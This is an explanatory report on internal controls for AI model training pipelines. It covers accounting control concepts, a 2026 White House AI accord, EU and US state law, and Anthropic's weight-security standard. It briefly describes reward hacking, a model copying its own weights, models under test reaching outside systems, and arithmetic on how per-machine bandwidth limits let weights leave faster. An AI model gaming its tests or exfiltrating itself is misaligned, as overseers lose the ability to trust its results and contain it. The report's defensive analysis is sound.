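# Internal controls over a model training pipeline: what they would consist of, how they can be tested and what they miss

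## What an internal control is and where it fits in training a model

An internal control is a check that an organization builds into its own work to prevent or detect a given failure. Accountants developed the idea to protect money. A company that makes thousands of payments a month cannot have a director watch each one, so it arranges the work to make mistakes and thefts hard to commit or hide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, describes internal control more broadly in *An Introduction to Internal Control*, as the whole system of rules, processes and procedures behind efficient operations, accurate reporting and compliance with the law.

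AI companies now borrow the term. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six of them promised internal controls over their most advanced models but didn't say what those controls would be. One reason to have controls is that training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model. Another is that nobody can tell from the weights who changed the training code, or whether the company tested this file or an earlier one, so evidence on those points has to come from how the company worked.

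### The accountants' vocabulary

Suppose a manufacturer buys steel and a clerk enters the supplier's invoice. The accounting software compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note, and blocks payment if the three do not match. A manager must approve any invoice above $10,000. At the end of the month, a second clerk, who cannot make payments, compares the bank statement with the list of approved invoices.

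All of this serves one control objective, which is that the company pays only for goods it ordered and received, at the agreed price. A control objective is the result a control should secure, stated precisely enough to check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201* (2007), calls an objective "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls". "Pay suppliers responsibly" would not qualify, because nobody could show that the company had failed to meet it.

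The software's block and the manager's approval are preventive controls, which stop a bad payment before money leaves. The comparison with the bank statement is a detective control, which finds a bad payment afterwards. Companies usually want both. A detective control is more useful when the problem it finds can still be fixed. A company may get an overpayment back from a supplier, but it can't expect to recover every copy of a stolen file.

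Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if people carried it out as written. The approval rule above fails on design because a clerk can split a $30,000 bill into four invoices of $7,500, and no manager will see any of them. Operating effectiveness is whether people carried out the control as written over a period. If the second clerk skipped the bank comparison in August, or did it without understanding the statement, the control's operation is deficient even if its design is sound. Under the PCAOB standard, the severity of a deficiency depends on what the control could have missed, whether or not it missed anything.

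GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for federal agencies, adds a question between the two, whether the organization put the control into service. It also calls for a separate judgment of each version if an organization used substantially different controls during the period. An AI company that rebuilds its training systems every few months would need several such judgments a year.

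Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can make a change, approve it and judge the result. In accounting, the classic division is between the person who holds an asset and the person who authorizes transactions in it. The State of Arizona's *General Internal Controls* (2015), a manual for state agencies, requires such a division as far as is practical, so that nobody controls every part of a financial transaction. If one clerk at the steel company could enter an invoice, approve it and check the bank statement, that clerk could pay a supplier that does not exist and then certify that the books agree.

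Two clerks acting together can still defeat a control that divides a task between them. The PCAOB lists collusion among the inherent limits of internal control, along with lapses of judgment and override by management, which is why auditors speak only of "reasonable assurance". Override is probably the hardest to guard against from within, because the managers who run a control can also order staff to bypass it.

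Another layer, general IT controls, matters most for AI. The block on mismatched invoices is software, so its reliability depends on who can edit it. A programmer who could loosen the matching rule on Friday and restore it on Monday would defeat the control without touching a payment. Auditors therefore also examine general IT controls, which cover who has access to programs and data, how the company changes them, and how it runs its computers from day to day. Guidance from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, AUASB (2021), includes separating the ability to write a change from the ability to move it into the live system, and controlling who may schedule and start jobs.

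If these general controls are effective, the PCAOB lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of an automated control, provided the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since. But an unchanged program may depend on data that has changed. The standard gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. Altering the table changes the results without changing the program. Much of model training similarly depends on data that can change while the code stays the same.

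### COSO and its guidance on generative AI

Most organizations that need an internal control framework use one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of 2013 has five components: the control environment (who is responsible for what, and whether leaders are committed to the controls), risk assessment, control activities (the checks themselves), information and communication, and monitoring. Seventeen principles describe these components in more detail. GAO's standards for federal agencies have the same structure. Under those standards, if one component is ineffective, the whole system is ineffective, so good checks do not make up for leaders who disregard them.

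COSO extended the framework to generative AI on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends that companies put models, their settings and the products of fine-tuning under the same access and change controls as any other IT asset. It also recommends that the people who can configure an AI system not be the ones who approve its outputs. In one of its examples, an AI agent posts accounting entries by itself only when its confidence in a match exceeds a threshold. Changing that threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record and a sample of results afterwards. A training team could apply the same rule to changes in a model's reward.

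The guidance nonetheless covers how companies use generative AI, not how models are trained. Its eight categories are kinds of use, such as extracting terms from contracts, reconciling accounts and drafting forecasts, and it repeatedly raises the risk that a vendor will update a model and degrade the customer's process. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, is the vendor in this case, so its controls have to cover the work that goes into the update.

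Other papers start from the developer's side. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, October 2023) noted that cybersecurity had a US government catalog of about 1,000 detailed controls in 20 families and that AI had no equivalent. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed pairing capability thresholds with protection thresholds. Once a model's measured capability reaches a set level, its protections must also reach a set level, such as a given success rate for containment, and development stops until they do. This gives controls a numerical target, but the target is derived from a tolerable level of risk to society, and a company still has to work out what it implies for specific rules such as who may edit which file.

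### The three lines

Internal auditors use the Three Lines Model to sort the people involved by their distance from the work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) issued the current version on July 8, 2026, as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new text keeps the model's core structure.

In an AI company, the first line is the researchers and engineers who prepare data, write training code and launch runs, and who are responsible for the risks of that work. The second line is the specialists who monitor and challenge them: security staff, risk managers, and evaluation teams if they are separate from the training teams. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board, makes no management decisions, and gives an independent opinion on whether everyone else's controls work.

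Specialists and auditors are easy to confuse. In the version of the Three Lines Model that the 2026 text replaced, the IIA held that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. An evaluation team under the head of research is therefore a check inside management, however good its work. Under that version, internal auditors also had to decline to give assurance on activities for which they had recently been responsible. That rule could be hard to follow in AI, because a person competent to audit a reinforcement learning system has quite likely helped to build one. External auditors are outside the three lines, and both the PCAOB and GAO exclude their work from a company's internal control, so a company cannot count the external audit as one of its own checks.

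### From data to release

A training pipeline is the path from data through training and evaluation to a model in use. A training run is one execution of the training code that produces or alters a model, and a frontier model results from many such runs. Both people and AI agents can change the outcome at every stage. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and starting jobs.

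**Data.** The company gathers text, code and images, uses programs to filter out duplicates and unwanted material, and decides what proportions to mix the rest in. Someone can alter the model at this stage by adding documents, loosening a filter or changing the mix. The collection runs to trillions of words, so nobody will notice a few hundred doctored documents by reading through it.

During pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training code adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. When hardware fails or the prediction error suddenly jumps, engineers go back to a saved copy of the model, skip a batch of data or change a setting such as the size of each adjustment. These repairs are legitimate, but they also change the model, and people make them quickly and under pressure.

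**Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Its content depends on the checkpoint the run started from, the data, the code and the settings, and a lineage record lists all four. The company has to write this record during the run, because repeating a large run later is very expensive and usually does not reproduce exactly the same weights. Small rounding differences between chips add up. Anyone who can write to the checkpoint store can swap one file for another, and read access is enough to steal the model.

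In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and a program called the reward code scores each attempt. The reward code may run tests, compare answers with a key or have another model grade them. The training code then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Changing one line of the reward code can therefore change the direction of every later update, even if the training code is still the version reviewers approved. The model also influences its own training, because training reinforces any answer that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the scoring.

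**Evaluation.** Staff measure what a checkpoint can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A person can alter the outcome without changing the weights by choosing easier tests, allowing fewer attempts, moving the passing mark or leaving out a bad result.

During **internal deployment**, employees use the model inside the company, often before its release. If they use it as a coding agent, it can change the data, code and checkpoints used to build its successor. If the agent works under an engineer's login, the log records its changes under the engineer's name, so a later reader cannot tell whether the agent or the engineer made a change.

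**Release.** The company opens the model to customers, usually with added instructions and filters. It may first store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing costs. This conversion is routine, but it means customers use a different file from the one the evaluators tested. The company needs either to record the conversion and test the model again, or to have a good argument that the difference does not matter.

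### Five control objectives

The points at which someone can take or alter a model suggest five objectives. The controls listed beside each objective are examples of how a company might pursue it.

| | Control objective | Where it applies | A preventive control | A detective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only approved people and processes can read or copy the weights. | Checkpoints, internal deployment, release | Access by named account, for a limited time | Alerts on unusually large transfers |
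| 2 | The company records and reviews every change to data, code and checkpoints, and the checkpoint it releases is the one it evaluated. | Every stage | Training jobs accept only reviewed code and registered data | Comparison of the released file with the lineage record |
| 3 | No one person can make a change, approve it and judge its result. | Data, training, reward code, evaluation | The system rejects approval by a change's author | A periodic search for changes with a single name on them |
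| 4 | No model enters internal or public use before it has passed set evaluations or a named person has signed an exception. | Internal deployment, release | A release gate that withholds access until the results are on file | A comparison of models in use with gate records |
| 5 | A model under test reaches only the systems that the test allows. | Training, evaluation | An isolated network with a short list of permitted connections | Review of connection logs |

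Objective 2 is what IT departments call change management, in which people record, review and approve changes, and can reverse them. The objectives also depend on one another. A passed evaluation under objective 4 is weak evidence if objective 2 fails, because the evaluators may have tested a different checkpoint. Anyone with write access to the checkpoint store can bypass the code review.

It is less clear how to meet Objective 3 when AI agents do the work. If an engineer has one agent write a change and a second copy of the same model approve it, the log has two entries but only one person has made a decision. COSO accepts validation of AI-related changes by humans or machines as long as it is independent, but two copies of one model have the same training and are likely to miss the same things. An automated reviewer can be a useful extra control, but it does not obviously provide the independent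 check that segregation of duties calls for.

The exception in objective 4 is a deliberate part of the control. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to proceed with a test incomplete, and requiring a signature at least records who decided and why. Management override will also happen through this exception, so the number of signed exceptions is a good indication of whether the gate holds anything back.

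### Theft, tampering, honest error and misaligned behavior

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and its reward code gives a point whenever a program passes a set of tests. Four different things can go wrong.

In a theft, an intruder or an employee copies the weights, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In a case of tampering, an employee might secretly add lines to the reward code that favor programs built on a friend's commercial product. In an honest error, an engineer's script might count a crashed test as a passed one, and the reviewer might overlook it.

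Misaligned behavior is a model's pursuit of something its developers did not intend. It can arise even when the reward code does exactly what two reviewers approved. For example, developers who want working software may reward a model for passing tests, and the model may learn to write programs that recognize the tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

These causes can overlap. The crashed-test error could teach a model to crash tests, and a misaligned model with enough access could copy its own weights or alter code. But the causes call for different remedies. Limits on access, change records and divided duties all check what happened against what the company authorized, and in the misaligned case the two agree. Similarly, the steel company's controls can show that it bought what its managers approved, but not whether it needed the steel. Objectives 4 and 5 partly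 address misaligned behavior. Evaluations may reveal it before the model enters use, if the tests are good enough to bring it out, and containment limits what the model can reach in the meantime.

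## The White House Accord of 2026 and the legal duties beside it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. It is two pages long, and signatures fill one of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, the AI business of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, but neither signed.

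The accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although the term usually means AI far more capable than people. It does so because Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.

### Four layers of checks

Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. Mascellino lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks these controls should cover. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). This provision follows several incidents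 in which models under test reached external systems.

The controls have three layers of oversight. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the problems are fixed.

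This is close to the Three Lines Model, but it's unclear which line the internal team belongs to. In Mascellino's account, the board committee hears from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is a form of internal audit. But the White House's later list of deadlines calls for a team to monitor model safety, which is second-line work. A team that monitors models is operating a control, so the company needs someone outside that team to audit the monitoring.

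The accord also covers only part of what can go wrong in a training pipeline. The clause on unintended access covers containment, and monitoring of capabilities and alignment covers part of evaluation, though monitoring a model is a weaker duty than holding it back until it passes evaluation. Neither Mascellino nor TechSpot reports any term on theft of the weights, changes to training data and code, or the division of duties. The phrase "internal controls" is broad enough to include all of these, but a company could probably leave them out and still claim to have met its commitment.

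### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some after meeting the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The White House published them on December 3, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments for each company.

| Deadline | Commitment |
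|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these dates had passed when Stan's article appeared on December 6. The roadmaps are the only item the companies have to announce, so they may give outsiders a first look at which controls the companies have in mind.

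An auditor needs standards to audit against, but the companies have agreed to hire their auditors at least a month before their own minimum standards are due. A company in a hurry might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work.

The January deadline for standards is also mostly a deadline for designing controls, because showing that they work in practice takes time. If a company starts on January 31 to require two approvals for every change to its reward code, an auditor will need perhaps a few months of changes to tell whether staff follow the rule. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

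### What the text leaves open

The PCAOB describes a control objective as a specific target, and a promise to monitor alignment is too general to be one. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it misleads its testers in 2% of trials. The company records the result, tells the board committee and carries on training. It has monitored the model's alignment, but whether its controls worked depends on what rate it had decided to tolerate, who could approve exceeding that rate, and what was supposed to happen next. The accord specifies none of these, so an auditor would have to take them from the company's own standards, and vague standards would limit what the audit could establish.

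It's also unclear what would count as a serious failure. Financial auditors grade failures by severity, and a company must disclose a "material weakness" to investors. Under the accord, an engineer skipping a form and a model breaking into another company's network are both just issues to fix. According to TechSpot, the companies apparently do not have to publish their evaluators' findings, so the public might not learn about either.

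Missing a date carries no stated penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no way of enforcing the commitments and that Trump called them "morally binding". Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could respond. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The commission might be the most relevant agency here, because although missing a voluntary deadline breaks no law, a company that told customers it had met the accord's terms when it hadn't could in principle face a deception case.

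### Who counts as an independent auditor

Some of the most specific criticism has come from people who would like to do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess the controls, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and one of the proposed remedies is accreditation. Another auditor made a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. The gaps both writers describe are real, though both have a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may compete with them.

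Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report, which readers may take as an endorsement of the whole system. For instance, an auditor could accurately report that a company logs every download of model weights from its main store without looking at the copies on research clusters. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside quality review.

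The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, according to TechSpot. This is less bad than it sounds, because companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but US law protects the independence of those auditors in other ways. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company's board has had to hire the auditor, rather than the managers under examination. The auditor may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems, the lead partner has to rotate off after five years, and the PCAOB inspects the audit firms.

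AI companies could copy much of this without waiting for a law. The accord's board committee is the natural body to hire the auditor and to hear about any dispute over scope. But the auditor is due by the end of December, and the committee need not meet until the end of January. If a company sets up a new committee for this, its managers may pick the auditor before the committee first meets.

An AI evaluator also depends on the developer in a way that a financial auditor mostly doesn't, because it needs access to unreleased models. A developer that dislikes one report can give the evaluator less access to the next model. Desai raises a related case, in which an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity flaw and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. An evaluator with one large customer will find it hard to resist that pressure. It would help if the contract guaranteed access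 for a fixed period and let the evaluator go directly to the board committee.

The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company that hires only one can still meet its December deadline, but the two have different skills. Evaluators know how to get a model to reveal dangerous abilities, while auditors know how to establish whether a company followed its own procedures over six months. An evaluator might show that a model can write working malware without knowing whether the person who approved its release saw the result. An auditor might find the signed approval but be unable to tell that the test behind it was too easy. Desai thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to judge a whole AI system.

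### The case for a short voluntary text

Some commentators defend the accord's brevity. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways and a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledged that it leaves questions open.

There is a decent argument for this view, because nobody has much experience of auditing the controls over a frontier training run, and a detailed rulebook written now would probably lock in some wrong details. Companies also change their training systems too fast for a legislature to keep up. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, as Duball recounts, and Congress was at an impasse anyway. Companies may at least sign a page of general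 terms. Meta refused to sign the EU's much longer code of practice in 2025 but signed this one.

Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, Mascellino reports.

How good a defense this is depends on what follows the accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the accord is a substitute for law, the missing definitions may not be added. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. That seems too strong, since a company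 can improve its controls without anyone suing it. But a company can also drop a voluntary control when the control matters most, which is when a competitor is about to release a better model.

### Binding duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU and California already have rules on internal controls in force, and New York's are due to start on January 1, 2027.

**European Union.** The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this class. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the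 power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

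Commitment 8 of that chapter assigns responsibility for systemic risk much more precisely than the accord does. A board committee or another independent body oversees the work. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. A different executive, who must not also run those activities, supports and monitors them. Someone such as the head of internal audit then provides assurance that the system works. This separates the monitoring team from the internal auditors, which the accord does not clearly do.

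Signatories must state which attackers their weight security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders. The chapter covers internal deployment less fully. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but the main report to the regulator is tied to placing the model on the EU market, so a company could use a model internally for some time before that report is due.

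The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators for many models and describes the expertise they need. A developer may proceed without one if a proper search finds nobody suitable. This exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but its use will need monitoring.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance that ensures staff follow it and how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or modification, including by insiders.

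SB 53 is unusually explicit about internal deployment. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

The act lets a developer decide most of what its framework contains, but a developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Controls promised under the accord therefore become legally enforceable if the developer writes them into its California framework. The penalty is small for developers of this size, though, and one that worries about it can write a vaguer framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, but private plaintiffs have begun to invoke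 the act as well. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over a hacking incident draws on it.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. Like that law, the amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

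Congress has tried to override state AI laws, but Duball reported at the end of September 2026 that state legislatures were still adding to them. Neither state's act requires an outside audit. California only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The accord goes further than either law on outside audits, but unfortunately it doesn't define an auditor.

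## Who can reach the model weights: Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

The White House Accord apparently has no term on theft of the weights, but Anthropic had already published a fairly detailed account of how it guards against theft. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. ASL-3 is one of several levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger protections as models become more dangerous. The ASL-3 standard includes deployment measures that make the model harder to misuse and security measures that make the weights harder to steal.

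Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out the need. The concern was that a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard's deployment and security protections are both needed, because a thief could run the stolen model on other computers without the company's filters.

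The security half aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This is too vague to be a control objective, because auditors could reasonably disagree about what "highly" and "most" mean. The controls and the list of attackers are more specific.

### The main controls

Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. Many are ordinary good practice at companies that take security seriously.

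**Least privilege** means giving each person only the access their job requires. Anthropic ties access to roles, requires a physical security key at login, ends idle sessions and restricts where staff may store weights. With these controls, a recruiter's stolen password should not give an attacker access to a checkpoint.

**Approval by a second person** is required before any employee can access the weights. The employee authenticates with a physical key, gives a reason and waits for authorization. An intruder who takes over one account still needs another person's agreement. Permission expires automatically, so few accounts can reach the weights at any given moment and security staff have less to watch. The control depends on the approver's judgment, and someone who gets 30 requests a day and knows nothing about the projects will probably approve them all.

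Programs read the weights far more often than people do. A training job loads a checkpoint whenever it restarts, and every computer that serves customers holds a copy. No one can approve each read by hand, so the accounts that programs use need their own limits, such as permission to load a model but not to write it elsewhere.

**Software allow-listing** restricts employees' laptops to approved programs. Anthropic says this blocks less sophisticated malicious software. It does not stop someone from misusing an approved program.

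**Logging and review** are the detective controls. Anthropic collects security events in one place, analyzes them automatically and raises alerts on unusual activity. It also plants decoys that no employee has a reason to touch, so any contact with one is suspicious. Some changes to code for sensitive systems need extra reviews, and each change carries a cryptographic signature that identifies its author. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Starting automated review there seems reasonable, as long as a person decides which files count as sensitive.

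The standard also calls for audits, including sample tests of the controls' operating effectiveness. Earlier outside audits had led to improvements in the design. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Every large company has some of these, but an auditor should ask for the list early, because one forgotten exception can let someone get around an otherwise careful approval system.

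### Which attackers the standard covers

The standard covers activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out state programs that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources.

ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" or state-compromised ones. In a footnote, Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone without even temporary access to systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has such access or can request it. These definitions depend on access rather than skill, so even a brilliant engineer counts as basic if they can't request access.

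So the standard does not require Anthropic to prevent theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights, and Anthropic could meet ASL-3 in full even if an engineer with approved access took a copy. Requiring a second person's approval probably deters some of these employees, and it certainly makes theft harder for an outsider using one of their accounts.

Anthropic justifies leaving out states and the strongest groups by arguing that the model should not add much to the harm they can already do. This is reasonable for a state with its own weapons scientists, but less so for an engineer with a grudge, who could publish the weights for anyone to use. A state could also lose control of a copy it had stolen. An insider might damage a training run without taking anything, which division of duties is meant to prevent.

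Version 2.2 of the policy widened the exclusion, which had covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. It took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since stopping a determined employee with legitimate access is very hard. But when a company narrows a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders can learn less from the fact that the company met it. An auditor should record which version applied and when it changed.

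Version 3.0, from February 2026, relied less on fixed standards that Anthropic had to meet before going further and more on published goals and regular risk reports. A later risk report still describes ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels and has a separate section on weight security. It also covers automatic monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, its coding agent. This monitoring matters for access because an agent working for an engineer may be able to open whatever the engineer can.

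### RAND's five security levels

Anthropic's levels are based on how dangerous a model is, while another scale widely used in AI security ranks defenses by how strong an attacker they can stop. That scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

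Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies, and SL5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable of them.

ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can access the weights, so it is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which includes insider threats. Anthropic cites the RAND report as guidance to follow "where appropriate" but does not say which RAND level it has reached.

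No leading company appears to have published its own RAND security level. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends a level for each dangerous capability, but these are targets, not measurements. Companies have some reason not to publish, because a low level would invite attackers and a high one would be embarrassing after a breach. They could still have an outside assessor determine the level and report it privately to the board committee that the White House Accord requires. Without something like this, directors can't tell whether "strong security" means SL2 or SL4.

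### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, a control it describes as more experimental. The limit takes advantage of the file's size. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending that out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed in a data center, but about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

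The limit gives the company time to stop a theft but does not itself prevent one. Someone has to see the transfer, recognize it and cut it off within those nine days. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the thief will already have more than a quarter of the file.

If the company stores each parameter in half a byte, moving the file out takes less than five days instead of nine. If the limit applies separately to each of 100 machines, the total allowance is 100 times larger, and the nine days fall to a little over two hours. The company should therefore cap the total for the whole environment and recalculate the time whenever it changes how it stores its models.

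Outbound bandwidth is also much easier to limit on a research store than on a system that serves customers. If a text reply streams at about 400 bytes a second, 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 3,000 replies at once. A service with a million simultaneous replies needs about 3.2 gigabits a second, enough to send out the whole weights file in 42 minutes. The company therefore has to check what kind of data leaves such a system, as well as how much.

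The calculation also depends on the network being the only way out. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they will probably scale this back. A limit at the data center does not protect those copies. Cloud companies hold copies too, and Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls. Delivering weights to a partner is legitimate, but the limit should still catch the transfer, so each delivery needs a recorded exception.

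Anthropic called its version of these limits preliminary in May 2025 and did not give the rate. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies they weren't low enough yet.

### Two events of October 2026

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder on September 30 behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The engineer had no authority to use the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research. The room had no camera at the time. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found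 in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the FBI alleges that a camera OpenAI then added filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had links to the Saudi state, including that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's family (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). If this is true, the case involves the kind of state-compromised insider that Anthropic's standard leaves out. OpenAI has its own standards, but the case makes it harder to treat such insiders as a remote possibility.

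A limit on outgoing data would not have helped, because a recording of a meeting is a tiny file. A company that protects its weights well can still lose the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published about ten weeks before OpenAI found the device, notes that a brief conversation can be enough to convey some of the know-how behind AI systems.

Later that month a new security startup, Cathedral, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they saw meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. The agents got in through business software from another supplier. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and had reached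 only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed the weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic's claim needs more evidence to support it, because OpenAI described only what its investigation had found so far.

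A finding of "no indications" of theft is more reassuring if a theft would probably have left some. Suppose that before anyone checks the logs, there is a 2% chance that an intruder copied the weights. If a copy would show up in the logs half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 1%. If it would show up 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

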